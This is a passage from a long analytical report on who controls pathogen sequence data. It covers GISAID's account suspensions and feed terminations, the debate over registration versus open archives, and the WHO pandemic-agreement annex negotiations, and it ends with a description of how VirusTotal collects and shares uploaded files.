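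Other critics objected to the terms themselves. In January 2021 Rolf Apweiler, co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, argued that the ban on public resharing slowed research into new variants, according to *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. His institute runs an open archive that competes with GISAID, but his objection does not depend on how GISAID treated its users. Hinrichs's case is harder to classify. The contract did not entitle her to bulk files, so GISAID could withdraw them, but it did not require GISAID to leave her repeated emails unresolved.

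### The Wuhan market data

Early in 2023, scientists outside China found and downloaded sequences that China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had uploaded to GISAID. The sequences came from swabs taken at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which many of the first known COVID-19 patients had visited. This data could help show whether animals that can catch the virus had been on sale there.

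On 13 March GISAID wrote to one of the scientists, Florence Débarre. The campaign group US Right to Know has put the emails online. GISAID (2023) told Débarre it understood that China CDC had a paper on the same samples under review and more data on the way. It said she was free to discuss her analysis with colleagues, but publishing first would "amount to scooping" and would break the duty to make best efforts to collaborate. GISAID had asked the Chinese laboratory about this, and the laboratory replied that a group of researchers had contacted it only to announce that they intended to publish. GISAID invited Débarre to send any evidence to the contrary.

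Eight days later, after the group had published its report, GISAID suspended the accounts of eleven people, including Débarre, Edward Holmes, Kristian Andersen and Michael Worobey. It said the suspensions were temporary, "pending investigation", and that it had imposed them because none of the authors had answered its first message. Without their ordinary accounts, the eleven could not use GISAID for any research, including work unrelated to the market.

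GISAID had a reasonable case. It gave a warning, asked the other side for its version of events and waited more than a week. Its rules exist to protect contributors such as a laboratory that has deposited data and submitted a paper, and if it ignored a complaint from one, it would soon receive fewer deposits.

GISAID's procedure was still poor. It took its account of the contact between the two groups from the laboratory that had complained. GISAID wrote that it had sent the first message to every user it then "knew to be in possession" of the data, but the published copy is addressed only to Débarre, so a reader cannot check whether all eleven were warned before they lost their accounts for not answering. GISAID also suspended them before it had finished investigating. The agreement permits this and makes no exception for findings of urgent public interest.

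GISAID later restored access, according to a Naked Capitalism blog post, *A Fragile Institutional Foundation Means Genomic Surveillance Is a Disaster Waiting to*, which relays a report in The Economist. The sequences had also disappeared from view for a time. GISAID said this happened because it hides records while contributors update them.

The suspensions led the Registry of Research Data Repositories (re3data) to change its entry for GISAID from open access to "restricted access" after March 2023. GISAID had cited the open-access listing in its own defence. GISAID's terms had not changed, so the earlier listing had been a mistake.

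### Science's investigation and GISAID's denial

In April 2023, Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen of Science published an investigation into GISAID for which they said they had talked to more than 70 sources. The South China Morning Post summarised their findings and obtained GISAID's reply.

The most serious allegation was retaliation. Scientists at Scripps Research in California had published a paper suggesting that the first publicly shared SARS-CoV-2 genome appeared on a virology discussion forum, whereas GISAID says it was the first to share whole genomes. On the day the paper came out, a researcher close to the Scripps team received a message from a GISAID representative called Steven Meyers that included the words "I warned you". The Scripps team then lost its GISAID data stream for about a week. GISAID attributed the interruption to a technical fault.

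GISAID prolonged the argument over priority with a statement on 21 March, the day of the suspensions. The statement was about the availability of data but also described GISAID's own history, and Quartz reported that this set off a new dispute about when the genome came out.

Enserink and Cohen also asked who Steven Meyers was. Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, had dealt with Meyers by email and telephone. When Kamil wrote to Meyers, the reply sometimes came from Bogner's account. Kamil and a second researcher both thought Meyers and Bogner had the same voice. Nobody in virology whom the journalists asked, including members of GISAID's advisory council, could recall meeting Meyers. Bogner denied that he and Meyers were the same person. GISAID's press office told Science that questions about pseudonyms "border on the ridiculous", and its later statement to the South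 China Morning Post did not address who Meyers was.

GISAID denied suspending users in retaliation, saying it had never suspended anyone except over legitimate concerns about compliance with its terms. It said most temporary suspensions followed a breach, such as posting data elsewhere on the web. It also promised better governance.

The timing of the message and the interruption at Scripps is suspicious, but data services do break down. GISAID's server logs might show the cause, but outsiders do not have them. GISAID could, however, have easily answered the question about Meyers by introducing him. Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, defended GISAID on separate grounds. He said that fieldwork is slow and expensive, and that GISAID lets the people who do it share early and still publish. He also thought that data should move to open archives after that first period,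 but GISAID said it had no plan to arrange this.

### Four data feeds

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern the data feeds that GISAID gave some scientists during the pandemic. Three of the four known cases involved a Data Connectivity Agreement, which GISAID signs with a named individual to supplement its ordinary terms. In a statement on 20 January 2026, GISAID stressed that all four people had lost their feeds but kept their regular access.

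Someone with an ordinary account can still log in, search and download sequences. But a website that tracks every variant in the world needs to download the whole collection repeatedly, which is hard to do manually.

Published accounts disagree about when the feeds stopped, partly because GISAID sometimes halted a feed well before it sent a formal letter.

| Feed | Began or agreed | Updates stopped | Letter ending it | GISAID's main reason |
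|---|---|---|---|---|
| COG-UK | 17 March 2020 | about January 2025 | 3 January 2026 | holder's password and data reached other people |
| outbreak.info | 18 October 2021 | by 12 February 2025 | 12 February 2025 | website left out of date |
| CoV-Spectrum | 4 May 2021 | by mid-October 2025 | 14 December 2025 | interface exposed individual records |
| Nextstrain | 30 January 2020 | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2025 | few people downloaded a related package |

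**The shared feed.** GISAID does not name the evolutionary biologist who held the first feed. *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) lists the projects that GISAID's statement referred to, and by elimination the first feed belonged to COG-UK, the consortium that sequenced the virus in Britain.

In its January 2026 letter, GISAID says that about a year earlier it investigated a claim that people without accounts had obtained data available only through GISAID. It traced the data to this feed by "inimitable attributes" it had added, presumably marks that identify copies. Its logs showed people opening the feed from many places. GISAID stopped the feed without notice, and the holder never asked why. But staff in a laboratory at a British university noticed and told others that "our credentials" no longer worked.

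If GISAID's account is right, this was a clear breach, because the holder had promised not to share the password and GISAID had told the same laboratory in July 2022 not to store GISAID data in a shared research environment. Logins from many places are weaker evidence than the marked data, since one person using rented computers could produce the same pattern. GISAID has not published the marks or the logs. The arrangement also suited a large consortium poorly from the start, because the consortium worked across many laboratories and GISAID would contract with only one person.

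**outbreak.info**, a website built at Scripps Research, tracked the spread of variants. Its developer had promised to update it daily, and GISAID produced a new data package for him every day. GISAID's *web application* (2025), a set of letters about the case, begins with a complaint, which GISAID received on 27 January 2025, that the site had shown nothing new for 37 days although the developer had continued to download the data. GISAID then checked its records and found that he had gone 46 days without a download, from 31 October to 16 December 2024. The two gaps cover 83 of the 88 days between 31 October and the complaint.

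GISAID ended the agreement on 12 February 2025. The developer appealed on 10 April and blamed changes to his software and staff. On 26 May Paura wrote on behalf of the Compliance Board to a colleague of the developer, who had objected to the outcome. He noted that the developer had neither told GISAID about the problems nor put a notice on the site, and that both men still had their ordinary accounts.

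The facts look solid, since anyone who visited the site that winter could have seen it was out of date. The penalty is harder to defend. An old chart does little harm to the laboratories that supplied the data, and GISAID mentioned no earlier warning in its termination letter. The appeal was not clearly independent either. Paura wrote in his letter that the Compliance Board made "the decision" and also reviewed the appeal. If he meant the original decision, the board reviewed an appeal against its own ruling.

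The letters do not support the suspicion that GISAID was retaliating, as Scripps scientists had accused it of doing in 2023. They came two years after that dispute and give a specific reason, and the developer concedes that updates were irregular.

Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) says that GISAID cut off outbreak.info's feed and the next two in October 2025 without justification. The letters show that outbreak.info lost its feed eight months earlier and that GISAID gave a reason, though readers may find it inadequate.

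GISAID has its strongest case in the dispute over CoV-Spectrum, a dashboard that compared how fast variants were growing. Its developer had promised to display only aggregate data, such as weekly totals, and to ensure that nobody could extract or reconstruct the sequences. In April 2023 GISAID refused her request to offer an API, which would have let other people's programs query the data.

According to *Web Application* (2025), GISAID's letter ending the agreement, the dashboard nevertheless ran on a database that anonymous visitors could query with an access key the developer had made public. GISAID says this exposed the details of more than 17 million sequences. The database listed where each virus differed from a standard reference genome rather than providing whole genomes, but anyone with the reference and a complete list of differences can rebuild the original.

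A search covering thousands of viruses returns only totals, but a visitor could narrow it by date, place, age and sex until only one virus matched, and the totals then described a single patient's sample. GISAID attached examples, including records from Australia and Austria, that it says it reconstructed this way.

In November 2025 the developer had stated on the dashboard that bulk downloads had never been possible. She and GISAID may both have been right, since there may have been no way to download the whole collection at once, but a programmer could still have fetched it piece by piece. GISAID has shown that someone could have done this, but not that anyone did. Even so, the agreement forbade giving others the means to do so, and GISAID had specifically turned down an API. Any custodian that promises contributors control over resharing would have had to close the interface. GISAID could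 perhaps have asked the developer to close it first, and left the charts up.

**Nextstrain.** On 1 October 2025, GISAID told Trevor Bedford, one of Nextstrain's founders, that it would drop Nextstrain's regional data packages and the weekly file he used to prepare them. The reason it gave that day was that its resources were limited and only 79 users had downloaded the packages from GISAID between March and September, 88 times in all. GISAID's *data packages made available for download* (2025) reproduces the correspondence.

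Bedford replied that the file had another, more important use. Bedford and Neher (2025) explain in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID first supplied it in January 2020 so that Nextstrain could update its public family tree of the virus. The packages came in May 2020, to let other scientists check the work without breaking the ban on resharing. A fact check published with that post reproduces emails from both months. Bedford and Neher also report that the tree's web page had more than 36,000 visitors during the seven months when GISAID counted 88 downloads.

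The dates support Nextstrain's account on this point. GISAID cannot have created the file in January for packages that did not exist until May, and it acknowledged in its letter of 1 October that it had agreed to support the tree in January 2020.

GISAID's second argument is better. On 16 October it wrote that Bedford had permission to use the data for one global tree and the packages, but had also used it for other trees and a forecasting dashboard without asking. Bedford and Neher answer that the packages had plainly drawn on several trees from the start. That answer addresses the regional trees but not the dashboard. Bedford had also not answered questions from GISAID's lawyer about his use of the data since January 2023, and he apologised for forgetting them.

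GISAID offered to produce the trees itself if Nextstrain sent its settings, and said it would look into doing this for all 56 trees. Bedford and Neher disliked this because they change their methods continually and want to keep their own analyses separate from other people's. The offer would also have let GISAID decide which trees appeared. Each side now blames the other for the offer's failure. In its January statement, GISAID quotes Bedford's 27 October email accepting the offer and says he never followed up. Bedford and Neher wrote in February 2026 that GISAID had not been in touch since their November post.

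Both statements can be true, because Bedford accepted in principle but nothing in the published letters shows that he sent the settings GISAID had requested. Ten days after accepting, he and Neher wrote publicly that the proposal was neither viable nor desirable, though they remained open to a version of it. GISAID's copy of his acceptance leaves out the text just before "In this case, I would like to proceed", so readers cannot tell what conditions he attached.

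Nextstrain's tree of GISAID sequences has not changed since 1 October 2025. The team still updates a second tree every week from GenBank and its partner archives, but it covers fewer countries because many deposit their sequences mainly in GISAID.

### Equal treatment

GISAID defends its handling of the feeds by a principle of "equal treatment of all users". That principle fits ordinary accounts, since everyone accepts the same contract, but not the way GISAID gave out feeds. According to Paura's letter, GISAID approached leading public health institutions early in the pandemic and offered them data streams, which it later extended to US agencies and the Los Alamos laboratory. Scientists outside government had to ask for feeds and sign separate agreements.

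Bedford asked GISAID whether outside websites could obtain a standard feed and how to apply. GISAID did not answer, and instead told him that nobody was entitled to one. There may be good reasons to favour public health agencies in an emergency, but without published criteria, a developer who loses a feed cannot show that GISAID treated someone else better for the same conduct.

A claim on X that GISAID demanded about $100,000 a year to keep providing data turned out to have no support. GISAID denied asking Nextstrain, CoV-Spectrum or outbreak.info for any money, and Bedford and Neher removed the claim from their post.

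### Bogner's conduct and the custodian's powers

The complaints about angry telephone calls, messages like "I warned you" and confusion over who is writing concern the behaviour of Bogner, or of a few people around him. If he retired, a courteous new president could presumably fix these problems without changing the contract.

The successor could still suspend an account without notice, refuse a feed without giving reasons and tell a laboratory that it had not tried hard enough to collaborate. The ban on resharing would still keep Nextstrain from publishing the data behind its trees. A kinder president might use these powers less often, but users would be relying on that president's character.

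The deeper problem is that GISAID does several jobs that other institutions divide between different people. In the outbreak.info case, it wrote the terms, received the complaint, searched its own logs, decided that the developer had broken the agreement and stopped the feed. The Compliance Board heard from him only afterwards. GISAID can still reach the right decision this way, and it probably did with CoV-Spectrum. But a developer who thinks a decision is wrong can take it only to a board that may decline the case, or outside GISAID to arbitration, which few academics could afford.

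The arrangement also makes it harder to find out what happened. GISAID chose which letters to publish and redacted them, and it removed a passage from at least one of Bedford's emails. Many of the scientists who spoke to Wadman would not be named because they feared losing access to GISAID. Because they stayed anonymous, GISAID could not answer their specific complaints, and nobody else could check them.

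## Do credit and registration bring in more data than open archives?

The best defence of GISAID's control over its users is that contributors would not deposit sequences without it. If that is true, GISAID's benefits could outweigh its faults, because scientists can learn more from 17 million sequences in a badly run collection than from one million in a well-run one.

### GISAID's figure

GISAID (2026) reports that the average country shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 sequences "exclusively via GISAID", with no copy in GenBank or the European Nucleotide Archive. The figure covers 222 countries and territories and 17.6 million sequences, as of 31 January 2026. It is an average across countries, so it doesn't measure the share of the world's sequences that are available only from GISAID.

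An average across countries counts each country equally, however many sequences it has. Suppose country A has 100 sequences, all exclusive to GISAID, and country B has 900, of which 10% are exclusive. The average of the two countries' exclusive shares is 55%, but only 19% of all the sequences (190 of 1,000) are exclusive.

The real countries' contributions are far more uneven than that. Jersey, with one sequence, counts as much in the average as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied about half of the total. If laboratories in those two countries had put copies of all their sequences in the public archives, the average could still be 90%, but less than half of the world's sequences would be exclusive to GISAID. GISAID's chart does not print each country's percentage, so readers cannot work out the true share. It also doesn't explain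 how GISAID matched records. If a laboratory used different names for the same sequence in two databases and GISAID missed the match, the figure would be too high.

GISAID has published a second chart for the 27 members of the European Union, covering 4.6 million sequences at the end of 2025. The average is again 90%, and a few countries again dominate, with Germany, France and Denmark supplying about half of the sequences. European laboratories are mostly well equipped and have a major public archive nearby. If fear of exploitation by richer countries were the main reason for using GISAID alone, Europeans should do so less than everyone else, but on average they don't. They may fear being scooped by one another, but the figure also fits the possibility that most laboratories simply upload their sequences only once.

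### Terms, habit and size

Only sequences that laboratories would otherwise have withheld or released later can be attributed to GISAID's terms. If GISAID had not existed, some laboratories that use only GISAID would have sent their sequences to GenBank, while others would not have deposited them anywhere. GISAID's figure doesn't distinguish between these groups. The licence lets contributors deposit elsewhere too, so a laboratory that hasn't done so may object to anonymous users or may be short of staff.

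Habit probably explains part of GISAID's lead. Laboratories that had deposited influenza sequences there for years already had accounts and knew the system when the pandemic began. Databases also differ in more than their access rules. WHO's *Attributes and principles of genomic data-sharing platforms supporting surveillance of pathogens* (2025) lists the types of data and metadata that platforms accept and how they check records. A laboratory might choose GISAID because its curators catch mistakes. The work of uploading also matters. *FAIR+E pathogen data for surveillance and research*, a proposal based on lessons from COVID-19, recommends a network of platforms that would submit data on laboratories' behalf, which would help those that are willing to share openly but have nobody to fill in the forms.

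An archive's size also attracts contributors, because a laboratory that wants to know where its virus came from will go where the other sequences are. Suppose that 60 of 100 laboratories choose GISAID for its terms, and the other 40 don't care about terms and join the larger collection. All 100 join GISAID, though its terms attracted only 60 of them. Once the collection is large enough, even some of those 60 might stay if GISAID dropped the terms. GISAID's present dominance is therefore better evidence that its terms appealed to early contributors than that it still needs those terms.

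Almost any scientist would say they value credit, so a survey would have to ask depositors what they would have done with the same sequences if only an open archive had been available. Their answers might still be unreliable. A comparison of deposits across databases would be more convincing if it followed the same laboratories before and after a rule change.

GISAID's terms may have brought in sequences sooner, even where they did not bring in more. Suppose a laboratory uploads a sequence to GISAID in the first week of an outbreak and to GenBank a year later, after its paper comes out. GISAID's chart would show that sequence as a duplicate, although scientists could get it only from GISAID during the outbreak. The terms probably brought in some data that open archives would have missed, and other data earlier, but nobody can estimate how much from the 90% figure.

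### What the restrictions cost users

In January 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to deposit SARS-CoV-2 genomes in GenBank or one of its partner archives, which let anyone reshare the data. The letter was part of the campaign for unrestricted sharing in which Rolf Apweiler criticised GISAID's ban on resharing. GISAID held about 700,000 of these genomes that March, some 4% of its present total, so laboratories made nearly all their GISAID deposits after the letter. Laboratories in most countries seem to have taken little notice of it, whether from conviction or inertia.

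The restrictions burden some users much more than others. A doctor who wants to compare one sequence with its relatives spends a few minutes registering. A team like Nextstrain's can lose its data feed, which also harms health agencies that never had a feed themselves. Think Global Health warns that if this happened in the next pandemic, agencies that rely on Nextstrain's ready-made analyses would have to rebuild that capacity in the middle of an emergency.

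Restrictions also make it harder to combine different kinds of data. Amber Scholz of Germany's Leibniz Institute gives an example in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, an NPR report from September 2026. To find out how a new virus enters human cells, a scientist must analyse the virus's genes together with data on human proteins. If using the virus data requires a separate contract, the scientist may be unable to combine them in a public tool, and Scholz expects "a huge amount of friction".

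Open archives also cannot tell contributors who used their data. *Open access or open extraction*, a sponsored article in The Brussels Times by De Lima Campos and Sylvester, describes what this means for a public hospital in Brazil. A nurse takes a sample, a public laboratory sequences the virus on a tight budget, and the result goes to a global database within hours. The hospital never learns who downloaded the sequence or what products it helped to create. Many older records in open archives also lack a country of origin, so a company that wanted to repay the source might not know where to send the money.

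Their example gives little support for registration by itself, however. GISAID registers every user, and by January 2026 it held about 271,000 SARS-CoV-2 sequences from Brazil. Its users had to credit Brazil and try to collaborate, but they did not have to supply vaccines. A list of downloads can show that a company had a sequence but not what the company did with it, and the list creates no duty to share a product unless the company agreed to one.

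### Pathoplexus and the time limit

Pathoplexus, a database run by scientists, lets contributors release a sequence openly at once or restrict its use for a time. If they release it openly, Pathoplexus also deposits it in the public archives for them. If they restrict it, nobody may use it in a publication without involving them until the restriction ends. According to *Introducing Pathoplexus*, an article from the public health data alliance PHA4GE, everyone can still see and download restricted sequences, and Pathoplexus passes them to the public archives when the restriction ends. Restrictions can last up to one year (Pathoplexus, 2025).

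Users of restricted data take on duties similar to those GISAID imposes, but more specific. Nextstrain (2026) tells its users that they must create and cite a DOI, a permanent identifier, for the set of sequences they used, and may have to offer authorship. It publishes copies of only the open sequences and sends people to Pathoplexus for the restricted ones.

Malik Peiris suggested a similar arrangement for GISAID, with early protection for the people who did the fieldwork and release to open archives afterwards. This suits a laboratory that mainly fears someone else will publish first. A year is usually long enough to write a paper, and after that the laboratory loses little by releasing the data.

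Pathoplexus's restriction would not have satisfied Indonesia in 2007, because it covers only publications, and a vaccine company can develop a product without publishing anything. Users do not have to register to download, so Pathoplexus has no list of people to contact if someone breaks the rule. To enforce it, Pathoplexus mostly has to rely on journals, other scientists and the embarrassment of being caught. These work fairly well on academics, who want good relations with colleagues, but much less well on companies.

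Pathoplexus could also provide better evidence of contributors' motives than GISAID's figure does, because its open and restricted options share a website, an upload process and curators. If contributors often chose the restricted option, that would show that they valued protection and were not choosing only from habit or convenience. An analyst would have to count only sequences that laboratories submitted directly, because most of the open data in Pathoplexus duplicate data in a public archive (Nextstrain, 2025). The test would also miss laboratories that distrust Pathoplexus and stay with GISAID. Think Global Health described Pathoplexus in 2025 as growing slowly.

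### The LISTEN principles

Carlson and Poisot, in *Engineering data equity*, propose keeping registration but limiting what the custodian can do with it. Their six principles spell LISTEN:

- Licensed: users accept binding terms before they get the data.
- Identified: users register and log in.
- Supervised: the custodian tracks access and gives information about it to others when necessary.
- Transparent: the custodian shares essential information with users and outsiders.
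- Enforced: the terms specify penalties, and the custodian applies them equally.
- Non-exclusive: contributors may deposit the same data elsewhere.

GISAID already requires a licence and a login, and lets contributors deposit elsewhere. It falls short mainly on enforcement and transparency, as the disputes over suspensions and feeds showed. Under LISTEN, anyone who accepts the agreement could have an account, free for individual researchers. Carlson and Poisot also suggest that custodians could leave metadata open and require a login only for the sequences. Scientists could then check whether a database had anything useful before signing up.

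They argue that such rules do not conflict with open science, because a licence that anyone may accept puts duties on the use of data without restricting access. That is true of a duty to cite a laboratory, but less so of their own ban on resharing. Users could not republish sequences that someone else had submitted, so Nextstrain would still be unable to publish the data behind its trees.

Carlson and Poisot also argue that some contributors will have little reason to share unless they expect benefits in return. This is plausible and fits Indonesia's behaviour, but they do not measure how many deposits depend on such benefits.

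An article in Think Global Health by the LISTEN authors proposes that WHO set up its own sequence database at its Berlin hub, perhaps using the free software behind Pathoplexus. It argues that a treaty should not depend on a private body that can cut off users at will. It also concedes that governments can cut a public database's funding, alter its data or block access during a political dispute. WHO would be less exposed to any single government than a national archive, but it depends on governments for its budget. A WHO database would therefore need protection from governments as well as from its own managers.

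### Two models before the WHO negotiators

Governments are now arguing over the same choices in a treaty. Indonesia's refusal to share samples led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, under which countries provide influenza viruses in return for fairer access to vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is meant to do something similar for other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Article 12 requires countries to share pathogens and the resulting benefits "on an equal footing", but leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

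*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), part of the "Geneva Telegram" series from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, compares two proposals that negotiators received in July, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. The proposals have more in common than their supporters' speeches suggest. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, sequence databases that WHO recognises, and binding contracts on sharing benefits. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace where the data came from.

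Under the Africa Group's model, countries keep their sequences in databases they choose, ideally national ones. Users register once with a central hub for a single credential. The hub sends their request to the country or regional database that holds the data, the analysis runs there, and the user gets the result. Users cannot download the raw sequences unless the country permits it. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, reports that manufacturers would also sign a contract with WHO, promising to donate 10% of any products they develop and sell another 10% at cost.

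The European Union's plan would let laboratories keep sharing sequences through the many databases they already use. Third World Network, which campaigns for registration and benefit-sharing contracts, describes the plan's three routes in a detailed critique. On the green route, users owe no benefits. On the orange route, they get access after promising to sign a benefit-sharing contract, and on the red route they must sign first. Some of the recognised databases would register users, while others would let people click to accept terms without giving a name.

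| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences stay | databases chosen by each country, ideally national | existing databases that WHO recognises |
| Registration | everyone, once | depends on the database |
| Raw downloads | only if the country allows them | yes, in open databases |
| When manufacturers take on duties | before access | before access, after access or not at all |

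Suppose scientists in Laos find a dangerous new coronavirus. Under the federated model, the university team in Toronto would log in to the hub, send its analysis to the Laotian database and get back a family tree or a list of mutations. A vaccine manufacturer would have to sign WHO's contract before doing the same. Under the hybrid model's green route, Laos could put the sequence in GenBank, and both the team and the manufacturer could download it within minutes. The manufacturer would owe nothing unless it had chosen to sign a contract.

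Laos might choose the red route, but that would have little effect if the virus had already crossed into Thailand and a Thai laboratory had shared its sequence by the green route. The two sequences would be nearly identical, and a manufacturer would use the Thai one because it carries no conditions. Offering several routes therefore gives each country less control than it seems to.

The federated model also has problems. The Africa Group argues that it would be fast enough, citing the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, which links 22 countries and answers a query in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is quick for a single query, but a scientist tracking variants has to compare sequences from every country with one another, repeatedly and with changing methods. A fault in one national database could also leave a gap in the results. The hub would have to work much better than one that only passes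 on queries.

The federated model could also give many more custodians the powers that made GISAID controversial. GISAID does not let contributors add their own conditions, but in the federated model, according to Cullinan, each national or regional database could add terms that users must accept before they receive any results. The treaty's members would set the overall rules, which might restrain a government that wanted to shut out foreign critics, but a user might still have to deal with dozens of custodians instead of one.

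### Registration or anonymous access

Supporters of registration argue mainly that nobody can enforce a promise against an unknown person. If users only click a box, WHO has to find out later which of thousands of anonymous visitors made a product, and then persuade that company to pay. Third World Network expects companies to dispute or evade their duties. Its statement to the July meeting adds that anonymous access increases biosecurity risk (Third World Network, 2026), presumably because nobody would know who had obtained the genome of a dangerous virus.

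Their case also rests on their experience of COVID-19. At the July meeting, the Caribbean Community recalled that its small island states had shared sequences promptly, then waited behind richer countries for vaccines because they could not pay as much. They doubted that voluntary measures would help them next time. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, makes the complaint on legal grounds. It argues that the annex cannot oblige countries to share pathogens while letting the users decide whether to take on any duties. The complaint is fair, because draft provisions published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, define participating manufacturers as those that have "willingly entered" a contract with WHO.

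Supporters of anonymous access reply that science moves fastest without conditions. David Reddy, who heads an international federation of drug manufacturers, points out in KBIA's report that companies could start work on COVID-19 vaccines quickly because Chinese scientists put the virus's genome online in January 2020. His example supports early release rather than anonymity, since a vaccine company would readily have filled out a short registration form to get the sequence. De Lima Campos and Sylvester also respond well to the objection that registration would stop computers from exchanging data automatically, noting that banks and hospitals already identify the programs that connect to their systems.

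Registration achieves little without a ban on resharing, because one registered user could post the whole collection on a public website, where everyone else could download it without giving a name. A custodian that wants to know its users must therefore also enforce such a ban, which brings back the problems for Nextstrain and the risk of unfair suspensions. People who call registration trivial tend to consider only the login, while their opponents sometimes wrongly treat every login as a barrier to science. According to Third World Network, even Pathoplexus told negotiators that registration was not necessarily against its values.

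The European Union also argues, according to Buder, that contracts covering all users from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and encourage firms and scientists to bypass the system. Whether they could do so depends on what other sources exist. A manufacturer may have to accept a country's terms if the virus has been found only there, but if it has reached fifty countries, the manufacturer needs only one laboratory that prefers an open archive.

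### Enforcing duties when products go on sale

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit that works on access to medicines, thinks negotiators are trying to enforce benefit-sharing in the wrong place. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that restricting data gives countries little reliable leverage, because manufacturers can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He adds that restrictions impede the collaboration that produces vaccines quickly, and that tracing a product to one sequence may be impractical.

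Governments have much more power over a company when it wants to sell a product. Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes text for the annex under which registering and selling a product would trigger the duty to share it. A manufacturer that applied to sell a pandemic vaccine would have to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access. This requirement would apply whether the company had used a sequence from Laos, from GenBank or from its own laboratory.

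In KBIA's report, Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that developing countries would lose their bargaining power if companies could use the data first. She says WHO might chase a company five years later, and "they can just say no". Her objection is strong against the EU's orange route, which, by her organisation's account, sets no deadline for signing a contract and no penalty for not signing. Love's plan is less vulnerable to it, because a company that said no would lose the right to sell its vaccine in every country that enforced the rule.

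The harder problem is whether governments would enforce it. In an emergency, few ministers would keep a vaccine from their citizens because its maker had not promised enough doses to other countries, and manufacturers would know that. Companies might have to sign beforehand, while a delay would still hurt them more than the public. The United States, a huge market for medicines, has also left WHO and is outside the negotiations, so an American company could sell at home without any such agreement.

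Even so, Love's plan would make a repository's job smaller. If drug regulators made sure that countries received vaccines, the custodian of a sequence database could concentrate on protecting scientists' credit, and a one-year limit like Pathoplexus's may be enough for that. After that year, anyone could copy the data. However, developing countries would have to trust foreign regulators for their vaccines, and after COVID-19 many of them would rather hold something that manufacturers need.

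### The state of the talks

Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year. It also told them to develop binding contracts with WHO, which makes a purely voluntary system harder to defend. More than 80 developing countries had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025.

The July meeting ended without a choice between the two models. By the eighth meeting, in September, Third World Network saw some convergence on procedure. A country that detected a dangerous pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO, and share samples and sequences through designated bodies, with permanent identifiers attached. Delegates still disagreed on whether countries would have a legal duty to do any of this. A delegate from a developing country said their side could not accept such a duty while rich countries refused to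 share benefits early in an outbreak. The terms do affect whether governments, at least, will promise to share, though they demand vaccines rather than credit.

The ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP news report, quotes the Brazilian co-chair as seeing "significant progress" on both access and benefits. Negotiators plan three more sessions, in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms they aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

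Meanwhile, the United States is making its own agreements with individual countries. Under some of them, the countries share pathogen data in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares these deals to termites in a half-built house and worries that they could bring down the common system before negotiators finish it.

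## How does VirusTotal collect samples, and who can see them?

People usually upload files to VirusTotal to find out whether they are dangerous, whereas a laboratory that uploads a sequence to GISAID usually knows what it has and wants credit for it. VirusTotal's arrangement dates from 2004. Its *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes an exchange in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and get back results from several antivirus scanners, while antivirus companies received new malware samples.

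### One file, from upload to search

Suppose a technician at a small shipping company finds an email attachment called invoice_march.exe, which the company's antivirus program let through. Before uploading the file to VirusTotal, she can calculate its SHA-256 hash and search the site for that. If somebody has already uploaded an identical copy, she gets the existing report without uploading hers. If there is no match, she learns little, because the attacker may have altered each victim's copy slightly.

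VirusTotal's *How it works* lists several ways to submit a file: the website, desktop programs, browser extensions and an API, which lets other programs submit files without human supervision.

VirusTotal uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists of harmful web addresses to check submissions. Each scanner that examines a file either flags it as harmful, usually naming the malware, or finds nothing. Some scanners run out of time or can't read that type of file. VirusTotal shows the scanners' verdicts side by side. It also runs the file in a sandbox and records its behavior.

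The technician and the companies whose scanners took part both see the results. The companies use them to improve their products. For example, a company whose scanner missed the file can learn that ten rivals caught it.

The report is also public. According to VirusTotal's guide *Reports*, anyone who searches for the file's hash can see the verdicts, the sandbox results, the file names used to upload it, and the dates of its first and latest submission. The report does not include the uploader's name, but VirusTotal collects personal information from site visitors and registered users, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

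Fewer people can get the file itself. VirusTotal passes it to the antivirus companies. Paying customers can download it and search the stored collection with YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. An analyst who finds an unusual phrase in invoice_march.exe can write a YARA rule that finds every stored file containing the same phrase. A feature called Livehunt applies such rules to new uploads and alerts the customer when one matches. An analyst in Seoul could therefore be reading the technician's file the same afternoon without the technician ever knowing.

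| What VirusTotal holds | Anyone with the hash | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | yes | yes |
| Uploaded file names, first and latest dates | yes | yes |
| Behaviour in the sandbox | yes | yes |
| Text extracted from the file | no | yes |
| Country and date of each submission | no | yes |
| Similar files | no | yes |
| The file | no | yes |

Anyone can read VirusTotal's reports, but its files are available only to partners and to people who pay or pass some screening. Claims Journal (2019) reported that academic researchers could also get uploaded files if they met certain criteria and promised not to use them commercially.

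### What uploaders and customers agree to

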